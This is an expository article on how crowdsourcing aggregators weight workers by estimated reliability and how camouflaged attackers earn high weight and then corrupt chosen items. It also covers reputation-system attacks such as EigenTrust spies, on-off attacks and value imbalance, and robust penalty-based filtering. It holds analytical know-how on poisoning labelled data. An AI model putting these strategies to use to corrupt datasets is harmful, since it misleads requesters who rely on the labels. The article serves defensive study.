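# Attackers who earn high reliability scores and then corrupt chosen items in crowdsourced data

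## How aggregators estimate reliability and turn it into weight

Crowdsourcing means splitting a large job into small questions and giving them to many people over the internet, often for a few cents each. Companies and researchers use it to label images, check whether two shop listings describe the same product, rate the mood of a text, and pick the better of two answers from a language model. The people who answer are called workers, and each question, image, comparison or measurement is called an item. Any worker may be careless, ignorant or dishonest, so the requester (whoever pays for the labels) normally collects several labels per item. The number of labels per item is called the redundancy. The requester then uses a rule called an aggregator to turn an item's labels into one answer.

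Many aggregators estimate each worker's reliability, meaning how often the worker is right, and give reliable workers more weight. This often improves the data, but it also gives dishonest workers a reason to look honest. A camouflaged attacker answers most items correctly to earn a high weight, then uses that weight to try to change the answers to a few target items. How much the attacker can change depends on how the aggregator calculates the weights.

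### Majority voting and the log-odds weight

The simplest aggregator is majority voting, which picks the answer with the most labels. For numerical items, the equivalent is the mean or the median. These methods treat all workers as equally reliable, so their results can be badly wrong. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a web search for the height of Mount Everest. The most frequent figure in the results, which majority voting would pick, was 29,035 feet. The correct figure, 29,029 feet, came from Wikipedia and was in the minority.

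Now suppose the requester knows each worker's accuracy p, the probability that the worker labels an item correctly. For a yes/no item there is a best way to use this knowledge. Give each worker the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

add up the weights behind each answer, and take the heavier side. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the worker is right, hence the name log-odds weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and state its conditions: the workers err independently of one another, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and the accuracies are known. Under those conditions no decision rule of any kind makes fewer errors.

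An example with three workers shows why. Their accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, so their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The expert says yes and the other two say no. If the truth is yes, this pattern of labels has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is no, it has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Yes is therefore four times as likely, and the expert should outvote the other two. The weighted vote gives the same result because independent probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41 equals ln 4 up to rounding. For any pattern of labels, the answer with more total weight is the one that makes the pattern more probable, and no method can do better without more information.

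Over many items, majority voting among these three workers is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than asking the expert alone. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time because it always follows the expert. Overruling the expert would take six independent workers of accuracy 0.6. The 2025 paper *Online Mixture of Experts* makes the same point with a committee of two, where the log-odds rule always returns the better expert's answer, and contrasts that rule with its own voting scheme.

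The formula sets no upper limit on weight. An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20, 0.99 gives 4.60, and 0.999 gives 6.91. At 0.5, which is no better than a coin flip, the weight is zero. Below 0.5 it is negative, so a label counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

The weight's lack of an upper limit causes a problem when the requester has to estimate p, because a worker with ten correct answers out of ten has an estimated accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that with estimated accuracies, no rule is best across all the values the true accuracies might take. For small samples they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which can never exceed 0.5 but cannot make full use of a single outstanding expert. The choice of rule also affects security, because a worker who only appears to be an expert can exploit a rule that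 relies heavily on one.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

One way to estimate a worker's accuracy is to use gold questions, which are items with known answers that the requester hides among the others. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, distinguish this hidden test from a qualification test, which a worker must take before starting. With hidden tests, the requester pays for answers it already has, while many workers dislike taking unpaid qualification tests.

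The alternative is to estimate the workers' reliability and the true answers together, from the labels alone. Researchers call this truth inference or truth discovery. It is circular, because workers count as reliable if they often give the accepted answer, and an answer becomes accepted if reliable workers give it. Aggregators therefore iterate. They start with a guess at the answers or at the workers' reliability, use each to improve the other, and stop when neither changes much.

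The classic method is from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often individual observers made errors in patient records when nobody had the patient's true response to compare with. Their model became a standard tool for crowdsourcing. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, set out the version for items with two possible labels, 0 and 1. Each worker has two accuracies:

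- α, the probability of answering 1 when the truth is 1
- β, the probability of answering 0 when the truth is 0

A further number, π, is the share of items whose true label is 1. The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

In the expectation step it holds α, β and π fixed and computes, for each item, the probability ω that the true label is 1. By Bayes' theorem,

ω = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B).

Here A is the probability of the observed labels if the truth is 1. It is the product of one factor per worker, which is α if the worker answered 1 and 1 − α if the worker answered 0. B is the probability of the same labels if the truth is 0, and its factors are 1 − β for a worker who answered 1 and β for one who answered 0.

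In the maximisation step, the algorithm holds the ω's fixed and re-estimates everything else. The new π is the average ω. A worker's new α is the sum of ω over the items the worker labelled 1, divided by the sum of ω over all items the worker labelled. The new β is computed the same way, with 1 − ω in place of ω and the label 0 in place of 1. The expectation step then runs again with the new values. At the end, the algorithm gives an item the answer 1 if its ω is above 0.5.

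The procedure, which Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure", can settle on a solution that is only locally the best, and a poor starting guess makes this more likely.

The expectation step is a log-odds vote in which a worker's two possible labels can carry different weights. A label of 1 adds ln(α/(1 − β)) to the case for 1, and a label of 0 adds ln(β/(1 − α)) to the case for 0. If α and β are equal, both expressions reduce to ln(p/(1 − p)), but they often differ. For example, someone comparing two product listings needs only one discrepancy to know that the products differ, but has to check every feature to be sure that they are the same. Such a worker might have α = 0.6 for "same" and β = 0.95 for "different". The worker's "same" then carries a weight of 2.48 and "different" only 0.86, because this worker rarely says "same" by mistake.

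### CRH, with an example by hand

A second method recurs throughout the research on attacks. Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability*, introduced CRH, short for conflict resolution on heterogeneous data, to merge databases that mix categories with measurements. It looks for the answers and weights that make the total weighted distance between labels and answers as small as possible. (A constraint on the weights keeps the problem from having a silly solution in which they run off to minus infinity.)

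Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, give the two updates for numerical items. The answer to an item is the weighted mean of its labels. A worker's weight is

w = ln(total distance of all workers / the worker's own distance),

where a worker's distance is the sum of squared differences between that worker's labels and the current answers.

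Take three workers who each read two temperatures.

| Worker | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 21 |
| B | 11 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 25 |

In round one all weights are equal, so the answers are the plain means, 12 and 22. A's distance is 4 + 1 = 5, B's is 1 + 4 = 5, and C's is 9 + 9 = 18, for a total of 28. The weights become ln(28/5) = 1.72 for A and B, and ln(28/18) = 0.44 for C.

In round two the weighted means are 11.01 and 21.01. The answers have moved towards those of A and B, so A's and B's distances fall to 1.02 each and C's rises to 31.82. The new weights are 3.50, 3.50 and 0.06. A third round would give answers of 10.54 and 20.54.

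C's share of the weight fell from a third to 11% after one round and to less than 1% after two. The feedback is strong because a small initial disagreement lowers a worker's weight, which moves the estimated answers away from that worker's reports and increases the disagreement. The calculation uses no independent temperature reading, so every number above would be the same if A and B had both been reading faulty instruments and C a good one.

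For yes/no items, CRH replaces the weighted mean with a weighted vote and the squared distance with a count of disagreements. In practice, Li and colleagues also prefer to divide by the largest distance of any worker instead of the total, which spreads the weights further apart. Zheng and colleagues run that variant on three workers and six pairs of products. After a first pass, the workers have three, two and one disagreements with the provisional answers, which give them weights of 0, 0.41 and 1.10. Only the third worker had labeled the sixth pair "same". That worker's weight exceeds the other two's combined 0.41, so the answer changes to "same", which is correct. The change also removes the third worker's only disagreement. The final weights are practically zero, 0.29 and 16.09, so the other two workers together can no longer outvote the third on any pair.

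(With the total as the divisor, the first-round weights would have been ln 2, ln 3 and ln 6, and the sixth pair would have ended in an exact tie. Details of this kind decide a surprising number of items when redundancy is low.)

### What weighting gains with ordinary workers

Weighting by estimated reliability is worthwhile only if it gives better results than majority voting. Zheng and colleagues compared 17 aggregators on five real data sets, with no planted attackers. The results below are for majority voting, Dawid-Skene, and the CRH variant that divides by the largest distance.

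| Data set | Labels per item | Majority voting | Dawid-Skene | CRH variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same product or not, accuracy | 3 | 89.66% | 93.66% | 89.81% |
| Same product or not, F1 score | 3 | 59.05% | 71.59% | 59.34% |
| Tweet positive or not, accuracy | 20 | 93.31% | 96.00% | 95.04% |
| Relevance of a document, accuracy | 4.9 | 54.19% | 61.30% | 59.02% |
| Adult rating of a website, accuracy | 8.4 | 36.04% | 36.05% | 36.50% |

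The F1 score is a better measure than accuracy for the product data, because 88% of the pairs are different products. An aggregator that always answered "different" would be 88% accurate but would find no identical pairs. F1 combines the share of "same" verdicts that are correct with the share of identical pairs that the aggregator finds. Dawid-Skene's F1 score is more than 12 points higher than majority voting's. The likely reason is that it estimates two accuracies per worker, which matters because "same" is much harder to establish than "different".

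On the other data sets, the gains from weighting range from nothing to about seven points, and weighting can make results worse. Two of the weighted methods, ZenCrowd and CATD, scored 48.21% and 45.32% on the document data, well below majority voting. On a fifth data set, where workers scored the emotion in a text from −100 to 100, the average error was 12.02 for the plain mean and 13.91 for the CRH variant. No method was best on every data set. Zheng and colleagues recommend Dawid-Skene as a robust choice, and plain majority voting for requesters who want something simple and can afford more than 20 answers per task.

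Gold questions helped slightly on the tweets, where twenty labels per item were already enough to identify the good workers, and only a few methods benefited much from them on any data set. Qualification tests improved the results marginally and sometimes made them worse.

The case for weighting is therefore strongest when each item has few labels, but a single heavily weighted worker also has the fewest other workers to outvote on those items.

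### Two assumptions an attacker can use

Both Dawid-Skene and CRH assume that a worker's reliability carries over from one item to the next. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that a source's reliability is consistent across the whole data set, which they consider "often valid in reality". This is a fair approximation for honest workers. In the temperature example, the requester might reuse the final weights for a third item, which only A and C have labelled. If A reports 50 and C reports 60, the answer is 50.2, whether or not A is telling the truth about this item.

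Some models let a worker's skill vary by topic or let an item's difficulty affect the chance of an error. In the 2017 comparison, they took longer to run and were not consistently more accurate, so a requester who thinks only about honest mistakes has little reason to adopt them.

The other assumption is that agreement with the aggregate measures accuracy. Without gold questions, there is nothing else to compare a label with. As Fang and colleagues describe the reasoning, a worker who seldom strays far from the majority is probably reliable. They add that most methods of this family presume benign workers whose errors are random. Gold questions remove the reliance on agreement for the items they cover, since they compare a worker's labels with real answers. They don't fix the first assumption, because a perfect score on the gold questions still earns a worker weight on every other item.

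In an example from the survey by Li and colleagues, three sources state the birthplaces of six politicians, and two of them place Barack Obama's in Kenya. Truth discovery still returns Hawaii, because the third source gave that answer and was right about the other five politicians. The survey reasonably presents this as an advantage over majority voting. But the aggregator cannot verify that the third source is right about Obama. It has only that source's record on the other politicians, so a false answer from the same source would also have won.

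Not every malicious worker exploits this. In the naive attack, the worker answers wrongly on every item. Miao and colleagues note that this may well be the best attack against majority voting, because every wrong label counts in full. It tends to fail against Dawid-Skene, because the worker disagrees with the others everywhere, so the estimated accuracies collapse and the labels lose their influence. The wrong labels can also help the requester. An estimated accuracy of 0.1 on both kinds of item corresponds to a weight of −2.20, so a wrong "no" counts as good evidence for "yes". Under CRH, a weight cannot fall below zero, because a worker's own distance is never larger than the total, so the naive attacker's influence only shrinks toward zero.

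An attacker who lacks a subtle strategy may instead control several worker accounts at once, known as Sybil accounts. These violate the independence assumption behind the log-odds weight. Six accounts with an estimated accuracy of 0.6 that all copy one another have a combined weight of 2.43, enough to overrule the expert with an accuracy of 0.9, although together they provide no more evidence than a single account with a weight of 0.41. If the accounts outnumber the honest workers on enough items, the aggregator ends up scoring workers by how often they agree with the attacker, and the honest workers' estimated reliability collapses.

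Accounts take money and effort to set up, though, and Miao and colleagues assume that an attacker can usually afford only a few. The naive attack wastes whatever influence those accounts have. The attacker does better by having them agree with the honest workers on items he could not overturn anyway, which is the idea behind the attack on Dawid-Skene that Miao and colleagues published in 2018.

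## Reputation attacks before crowdsourcing, 1985 to 2009

People were earning trust with honest work and then using it to deceive long before crowdsourcing. Economists were analysing this strategy by 1985. In the 2000s, computer scientists encountered it in file-sharing networks and online markets, where strangers had to decide whom to deal with. Designers gave each participant a reputation, a score calculated from past behaviour, and some participants could gain by building up a good score and then abusing it.

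### The informant who waits

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust an informant without knowing whether the informant is a friend or an enemy. Claims of friendship prove nothing, because an enemy would make them too, so the listener can judge only by actions. An informant who keeps providing accurate and valuable information becomes credible, which gives an enemy a reason to behave like a friend for a while. Sobel describes when the informant benefits from exploiting that reputation. He also explains how honest people can sustain long arrangements without binding contracts, since a good reputation is worth keeping.

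In a hypothetical case, an enemy agent reports to a commander who acts on every report until he catches the agent lying, then ignores him. Nine reports in ten are about minor matters. On these, the agent gains 1 by lying and loses 1 by telling the truth, because a true report helps the other side. One report in ten is about a major operation, where a lie gains him 20. After each true report, there is a 5% chance that his posting ends. If he lies about a minor matter today, he gains 1 and nothing more. If he tells the truth today and waits for a major operation to lie about, he can expect to gain about 6.2, after subtracting the losses from his true reports. Waiting is better whenever a lie about a major operation gains him more than about 12.

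The commander in this example is naive. A shrewder one would be more suspicious of reports about major operations, since an enemy would save his lie for those. Most reputation systems have the naive commander's weakness, because they calculate one score per participant and apply it regardless of the stakes.

It also matters who sets the stakes. In later work on advice, Atakan and colleagues (2020) consider an investor who decides how much money to risk before hearing the adviser, and an adviser who controls which investments the client sees. A crowdsourcing worker can't make an item important, but can choose which items to lie about.

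### EigenTrust and the peers who serve good files

In the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, users (known as peers) downloaded files directly from one another's computers. Anyone could join anonymously, and some peers answered almost every search with a decoy, a file that was corrupt or mislabelled. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a way to identify these peers from everyone's download history.

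Each peer i first counts its good downloads from each other peer j and subtracts the bad ones. EigenTrust sets negative results to zero and divides by the peer's total, so that each peer has exactly one unit of trust to distribute. Call the share that i gives to j c_ij. The global trust in peer j is then

t_j = (1 − a)(c_1j t_1 + c_2j t_2 + … + c_nj t_n) + a p_j.

The sum in brackets adds all n peers' opinions of j, each weighted by the trust in the peer who holds it. The last term reserves a fraction a of all trust for a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders, and p_j is peer j's share of that fraction. The trust values depend on one another, so the algorithm computes them iteratively, as truth inference does. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the values settled in fewer than ten rounds.

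Peers then choose download sources at random, with probabilities proportional to trust. (A tenth of the choices go to peers with zero trust, because newcomers could otherwise never earn any.)

EigenTrust worked well in simulation against peers who always served bad files. When 40% of the peers were malicious and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Much of that 10% came from honest peers, who made mistakes in 5% of their uploads. The pre-trusted peers were essential because without them, a group of malicious peers could greatly raise its own trust by vouching for one another.

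Kamvar and colleagues then let the malicious peers camouflage themselves by serving good files part of the time. Twenty malicious peers joined 53 good ones. They did the most harm when half their files were good, and 28% of all download requests then returned a bad file. The scoring rule helps explain this peak. A peer that serves more bad files than good ones gets a negative balance, which EigenTrust turns into zero trust, while a peer that serves mostly good files keeps its trust but has fewer chances to do damage.

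Kamvar and colleagues took some comfort from the number of good files this camouflage required. In one run, the malicious peers had to serve 1,850 good files to place 5,000 bad ones. When the attackers divided the work, "spies" served only good files and gave all their trust to accomplices, who served only bad ones. This reduced the number of good files needed for 5,000 bad downloads to between 400 and 500.

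A network of four peers shows how the spies' trust travels. Let a be 0.2, and let the founder be the only pre-trusted peer.

- The founder has had six good downloads from an ordinary peer and four from a spy.
- The ordinary peer has had five from the founder and five from the spy.
- The spy gives all its trust to a vandal.
- The vandal gives trust to nobody, and in such cases EigenTrust passes the peer's unit of trust to the founder.

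The trust values settle at 0.42 for the founder, 0.20 for the ordinary peer, 0.21 for the spy and 0.17 for the vandal. The vandal has never served a good file, yet it has almost as much trust as the ordinary peer. EigenTrust relies on the assumption that peers who provide honest files also give honest opinions of others, and the spy violates that assumption.

The EigenTrust paper has only one paragraph on the attack closest to camouflage in crowdsourcing, in which a peer sends a virus in place of one particular file, once in every hundred requests, and otherwise serves the real file. Kamvar and colleagues say that EigenTrust does not address this threat. Their scoring rule subtracts bad uploads from good ones. Over 100 uploads to the same user, the virus sender has 99 good and one bad, for a balance of 98, while an honest peer with the 5% error rate used in the simulations has a balance of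 90. Any threshold on the balance that removed the attacker would therefore also remove the typical honest peer.

In 2003, researchers considered attackers who earned a good reputation before cheating a minor problem, because people mostly used file-sharing networks to trade music and video, and most attackers were naive. The common attack was to flood the network with decoys.

### How quickly should a score forget?

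A long good record protects its owner. Take a score that many systems have used in some form:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

The score is the number of good acts plus 1, divided by the total number of acts plus 2, so a newcomer starts at 0.5. After 98 good acts, the score is 99/100, or 0.99. Ten bad acts then lower it only to 99/110, or 0.90. Someone who looks only at the score would still deal with this person, even though the last ten partners were all treated badly.

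The obvious remedy is to count recent behaviour more heavily. Before adding each new act, the system multiplies both old counts by a forgetting factor, say 0.9. The good count of a perfectly honest participant then levels off at 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the score levels off at 11/12, or 0.92. Five bad acts lower the score to 0.58. But five good acts then raise it to 0.72, and 29 in total raise it above 0.90. Recovery is far slower without forgetting, as the participant who fell from 0.99 to 0.90 would need 990 good acts to get back to 0.99.

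The factor that makes a reputation score fall quickly after bad behaviour also makes it recover quickly after good behaviour, so an attacker can exploit it by alternating between the two. Wireless network researchers call this an on-off attack.

In *TrustGuard*, Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005) studied attackers who build a good reputation and then exploit it. They proposed measuring an attacker's cost as the long-run average of the quality of its current behaviour minus its current trust, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is positive while the attacker behaves better than its reputation and negative while it exploits that reputation. A good system makes the cost as high as possible. If the trust score simply follows current behaviour, the cost is close to zero.

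TrustGuard calculates trust from the current rating R, the average rating H over a fixed number of past intervals, and the difference between them:

trust = αR + βH + γ(R − H).

The factor γ is larger when behaviour gets worse than when it improves, so trust falls faster than it rises. In one experiment α was 0.2, β was 0.8, and γ was 0.2 for a decline and 0.05 for an improvement. Suppose H is a plain average over five intervals and a node (a computer in the network) with a perfect record turns bad. Its trust drops to 0.60 at once and to 0.12 by the fifth bad interval. If it then behaves well, its trust starts at 0.25, reaches 0.85 in the fifth good interval and returns to 1.00 in the sixth, when the bad intervals no longer affect the score.

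A longer history makes it harder for attackers to switch between good and bad behaviour. Srivatsa and colleagues simulated attackers who switched every ten intervals, and compared histories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals. The effort required of the attackers was in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02, so the longest history demanded nearly five times as much as the shortest. Storing a very long history is impractical for a large network, so TrustGuard keeps fine detail for the recent past and increasingly coarse averages for earlier periods. Eight stored numbers can then cover about 256 intervals. Srivatsa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the length of the history can still wait for past misbehaviour to drop out of it. They conclude that attackers need the least effort when they match their oscillation to that length. Sudden regular switches also take less effort than random or gradual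 ones.

The idea behind TrustGuard's two values of γ also appears in research on adaptive forgetting, where the forgetting factor depends on how the participant behaves. In *Defense of trust management vulnerabilities in distributed networks*, Sun, Han and Liu (2008) identified five attacks on methods of establishing trust and examined defences against them. The networks they considered included mobile ad hoc networks, in which devices pass on one another's messages without fixed infrastructure. Yu, Li and Liu proposed a trust model with adaptive forgetting for the same kind of network and reported that it resisted on-off attacks in simulation.

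The simplest version uses two forgetting factors, so that bad acts fade more slowly than good ones. The table applies the score above to someone with a long honest record, first with no forgetting (after 98 good acts), then with a factor of 0.9 for all acts, and finally with 0.9 for good acts and 0.98 for bad ones.

| Forgetting | Honest record | After 5 bad acts | After 5 more good acts | Good acts to get back to 0.90 |
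|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 | stays above |
| 0.9 for all acts | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 29 |
| 0.9 for good, 0.98 for bad | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 153 |

Slow forgiveness makes the on-off attack much less attractive, but it also lowers the scores of honest people. A worker who is right 95% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would in the long run score 0.95 without forgetting, about 0.88 with a factor of 0.9, and only about 0.75 with the two different factors. In *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015) tried to design a redemption scheme, a way to regain lost trust, that can tell temporary errors from disguised malice. They tested it in a simulated wireless sensor network. Such a scheme needs the two to follow different patterns, as they do when an on-off attacker's bad acts come in bursts. The bad acts of the virus sender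 who strikes once in a hundred uploads differ very little in pattern from occasional errors.

Forgetting also limits how much weight anybody can earn. With a factor of 0.9, a score cannot exceed 11/12, which corresponds to a log-odds weight of 2.40, compared with 4.60 for a score of 0.99. This limit reduces the influence of real experts as well as camouflaged attackers.

### Honest on the cheap sales

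The scores described so far count every act equally. A seller can exploit this by delivering many cheap goods and then taking payment for an expensive one without delivering it. After 100 honest sales of $5 and one fraudulent sale of $500, the seller's score is 101/103, or 0.98, although half of the buyers' money went to the fraudulent sale.

Kerr and Cohen (2009) called this value imbalance in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* and tested it in a simulated market. They had noticed that researchers usually evaluated reputation systems against sellers who cheated at random. Their market had 100 buyers and three groups of 250 sellers. One group was honest, one cheated on a random half of its sales, and one followed a deliberate strategy. Buyers discovered a fraud 14 days after paying and reported it truthfully. An honest seller kept a quarter of the price as profit, while a cheat kept all of it.

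They ran the market with five systems. The Beta Reputation System uses counts of honest and dishonest sales, as the score above does. TRAVOS uses the same statistics, but each buyer stops asking others once it has enough of its own experience with a seller. Yu and Singh's system also consults other buyers when a buyer's own experience falls short. Tran and Cohen's system uses only the buyer's own experience. In Basic Trunits, the market operator requires sellers to put up units of trust in proportion to the value of each sale, and a seller who cheats loses them.

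The table gives the cheating sellers' average profit as a percentage of the honest sellers'. Above 100, cheating pays better than honesty.

| System | Cheats at random | Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, opens a new account | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 139% | 146% |
| Beta | 63% | 59% | 126% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 74% | 225% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 270% | 200% |
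| Basic Trunits | 0% | 101% | 35% |

Four of the five systems made random cheating unprofitable, and three of those four failed against value imbalance. Under Beta, the strategic sellers sold 20% less than the honest ones and still earned 26% more. TRAVOS did worst, probably because experienced buyers had stopped listening to one another's warnings. The tests favored the systems in that all reviewers were honest and Kerr and Cohen did not tune the attacks. But two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, far more than most real markets could survive. Each figure comes from a single run, though Kerr and Cohen report that other runs gave very similar results.

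Basic Trunits resisted the attack because it takes the value of each sale into account. PeerTrust, another system for peer-to-peer networks, similarly includes a factor that separates mission-critical transactions from less important ones, according to the survey chapter *Reputation Management Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks*. In the example above, weighting each sale by its price would cut the seller's score from 0.98 to 0.50.

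This remedy requires the system to know the stakes in advance. A sale has a price, but most items in a labelling job pay the same few cents, and the requester may not know which of them an attacker cares about. The remedy also does not help against a seller who is about to leave the market. This seller no longer needs a reputation and can cheat as much as possible before leaving, much as Sobel's informant exploits the trust he has earned. Kerr and Cohen consider this extremely difficult to prevent.

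### When nobody discovers the lie

In all these settings the victim eventually finds out. The commander loses the battle, the downloader opens a corrupt file, or the buyer never receives the parcel. The act is then recorded as bad, and the designers must decide how much weight to give it. The influence limiter, a 2007 proposal for recommender systems, caps a rater's influence according to how useful the rater's past ratings proved, so it also depends on learning the outcome later.

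A requester who uses truth inference without gold questions has no such moment of discovery, and the attacker's own label helps form the answer it is judged against. Suppose an attacker and three honest workers each have 98 correct labels, and the attacker, with help from other accounts, gets a false answer accepted on the next item. Under the simple score, the attacker rises from 0.990 to 100/101, or 0.9901, while each honest worker falls to 99/101, or 0.980. A longer history or slower forgiveness would not help, because the record contains no bad act by the attacker. It would only prolong the penalty for the honest workers.

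Srivatsa and colleagues recognized in TrustGuard that a node could provide excellent service and still submit malicious ratings of its competitors. TrustGuard therefore lets each node compare other nodes' ratings with its own experience of the same partners, and give more weight to raters whose past ratings matched. In their simulations, this worked better than weighting raters by general reputation when there were many malicious nodes or when those nodes colluded. The comparison requires first-hand knowledge, which a crowdsourcing requester has only for the gold questions.

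Attackers also give up less for camouflage in crowdsourcing. Kamvar and colleagues counted every good file that a malicious peer served as a loss to the attacker, and Sobel's informant has to help the listener to win credibility. A crowdsourcing worker collects the normal fee for each honest label, so the requester pays for the camouflage. A failed lie can still damage the attacker's reputation, because the aggregator records it as a disagreement.

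## Guarantees against arbitrary dishonest workers, 2014 to 2018

Designers of reputation systems usually tested them against a short list of attacks, and an attack missing from the list could still succeed. From 2014 on, several crowdsourcing theorists tried to prove results that hold whatever the dishonest workers do. Such a result covers camouflaged attackers even if nobody considered them. Its usefulness depends on its assumptions about the honest workers and on the quantity it limits.

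### Penalties for disagreement

*Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2014) considers yes/no items labelled by honest workers, who make random mistakes at a fixed rate, and adversaries, who may do anything, including giving correct labels when it suits them. The requester has no gold questions, so the method uses only conflicts, which are items that received both answers, and penalises the workers involved. The requester then removes those with the highest penalties and runs any aggregator on the remaining labels.

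The simpler version, the soft penalty, assigns one unit of penalty to each answer on a conflict item and divides that unit equally among the workers who gave the answer. If four workers say yes and one says no, each worker who said yes receives a penalty of 1/4 and the worker who said no receives a penalty of 1. A worker's overall penalty is the average over the conflict items they labelled.

The longer journal version, *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2017), contains the fullest analysis. If there are no adversaries and the average accuracy is above one half, more accurate workers have lower expected penalties. Jagabathula and colleagues also analysed adversaries who answer yes to everything, a common behaviour in practice. In one of their data sets, about 30% of the workers gave the same label throughout. The soft penalty separates such workers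 from honest ones only if the share of honest workers times their average accuracy exceeds one half. With an average accuracy of 0.8, more than 62.5% of the workers must be honest.

That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the required share also rises with the proportion of items whose true answer is yes. If 90% of the true answers are yes, a worker who always says yes is right 90% of the time without looking at the items. This crude form of camouflage makes the worker harder to detect.

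Deliberate camouflage works better. Suppose an attacker has labelled ten conflict items. On nine, the attacker is in a majority of four against one, and on the tenth, the target, the attacker is alone. The penalty is (9 × 0.25 + 1)/10 = 0.325, the same as for an honest worker who makes one mistake in ten under the same conditions.

### One culprit per side

Jagabathula and colleagues knew that colluding adversaries could manipulate the soft penalty, and designed the hard penalty for that case. For each conflict item, one worker on each side takes the whole unit of penalty. The algorithm chooses these workers to spread the units as evenly as possible, by minimising the sum of d(d + 1)/2 over all workers, where d is the number of units a worker takes. The result is an optimal semi-matching. A few attackers who cause many conflicts therefore take many units each, while honest workers can spread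 theirs among themselves.

The aggregator can also use the penalties to decide items directly. It compares the total penalties of the two workers who took an item's units and accepts the answer from the worker with the lower total. If the totals are equal, it chooses between the two answers at random.

For example, take 12 items and six honest workers who never make mistakes. Each worker labels four items, so every item has two honest labels. Three attackers label all 12 items wrongly.

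- Majority voting gets every item wrong, by three votes to two, and so does Dawid-Skene if it starts from the majority answers.
- The soft penalty is 1/3 for each attacker and 1/2 for each honest worker, so the filter removes honest workers first.
- Under the hard penalty, the six honest workers share 12 units and take two each. The three attackers share the other 12 and take four each. The penalty-based aggregator gets every item right.

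How well does this hold up against other strategies? Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the units that the honest workers would take if every item were in conflict, from the largest down. With k attackers and honest workers who never err, Jagabathula and colleagues prove that no strategy can make more than

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k

items come out wrong, provided that at most one attacker gives any correct labels. If more of them do, the sum runs to d_2k. The 2014 version required perfect honest workers. The 2017 version also allows a fraction ε of them to make mistakes, as long as each item has at least one correct honest label, and adds one term to the sum for each of these workers.

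Camouflaged attackers give some correct labels, so the weaker limit applies to them. In the example, three attackers who never give a correct label can corrupt at most six items, but the limit for three camouflaged attackers is 12, which is every item. Jagabathula and colleagues attribute the doubling to their method of proof and conjecture that the smaller limit always holds.

### Damage that no aggregator can prevent

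Jagabathula and colleagues also used a camouflaged attack to prove that some damage is unavoidable. Suppose two honest workers have labelled the target item. Two attackers copy their labels on every other item and reverse them on the target. The requester sees two pairs of workers with opposite answers on the target and identical records on everything else. If the true answer had been the opposite, the table of labels would have been the same, except that the pairs' names would be swapped. An aggregator that ignores names therefore gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one.

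For larger groups of k attackers, the theorem uses the largest set of items labelled by at most k honest workers in total. If this set has N items, the attackers can cause at least N/2 errors under any rule that ignores the identities of workers and items, for some assignment of true answers. When each item has r honest labels, N is at least k/r, rounded down, so thirty attackers facing three honest labels per item can corrupt at least five items. Increasing the number of honest labels per item reduces this minimum in proportion.

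### Does agreeing with the majority defeat the scheme?

In their 2018 paper on a disguised attack against Dawid-Skene, Miao and colleagues named the two papers by Jagabathula and colleagues as the most relevant earlier work. They argued, but did not test, that the schemes in those papers classify workers who agree with the majority as normal and so will fail to detect attackers who agree with it on some items.

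The objection is sound for the soft penalty, as the 0.325 example shows. It does not contradict any theorem, because the soft penalty's guarantees cover only honest workers and workers who always give the same answer.

Jagabathula and colleagues had already proved that attackers can make themselves indistinguishable from honest workers, so that even someone who knows the number of attackers can only guess which group is which. This is a stronger limit on detection than the objection claims. But the hard penalty can limit the damage without detecting the attackers. Its upper limit on the number of wrong items also applies to attackers who agree with the majority, although it may be too loose to be useful.

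The guaranteed limit applies only to the aggregator that compares penalties item by item. It does not cover removing high-penalty workers and then running Dawid-Skene, which is how Jagabathula and colleagues used the penalties in their experiments.

Those experiments give little evidence about camouflage. The workers removed by the hard-penalty filter included some who gave nearly everything the same label and others whose labels were unrelated to the truth. On five real data sets, the filter raised the accuracy of majority voting by between 0.5 and 6.2 percentage points. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the table reports the best result from removing one to ten workers for each data set, and a requester without an answer key could not tell which number of removals was best.

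In the 2014 paper's simulations, about 30 of 100 workers were adversaries who answered at random, always answered wrongly, or always answered yes. None used camouflage. When the always-wrong adversaries had labelled many items, filtering out 15 workers increased the number of errors under Dawid-Skene's algorithm by 49%, because it removed false labels that the algorithm had been using as evidence for the opposite answers.

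### When most of the workers are dishonest

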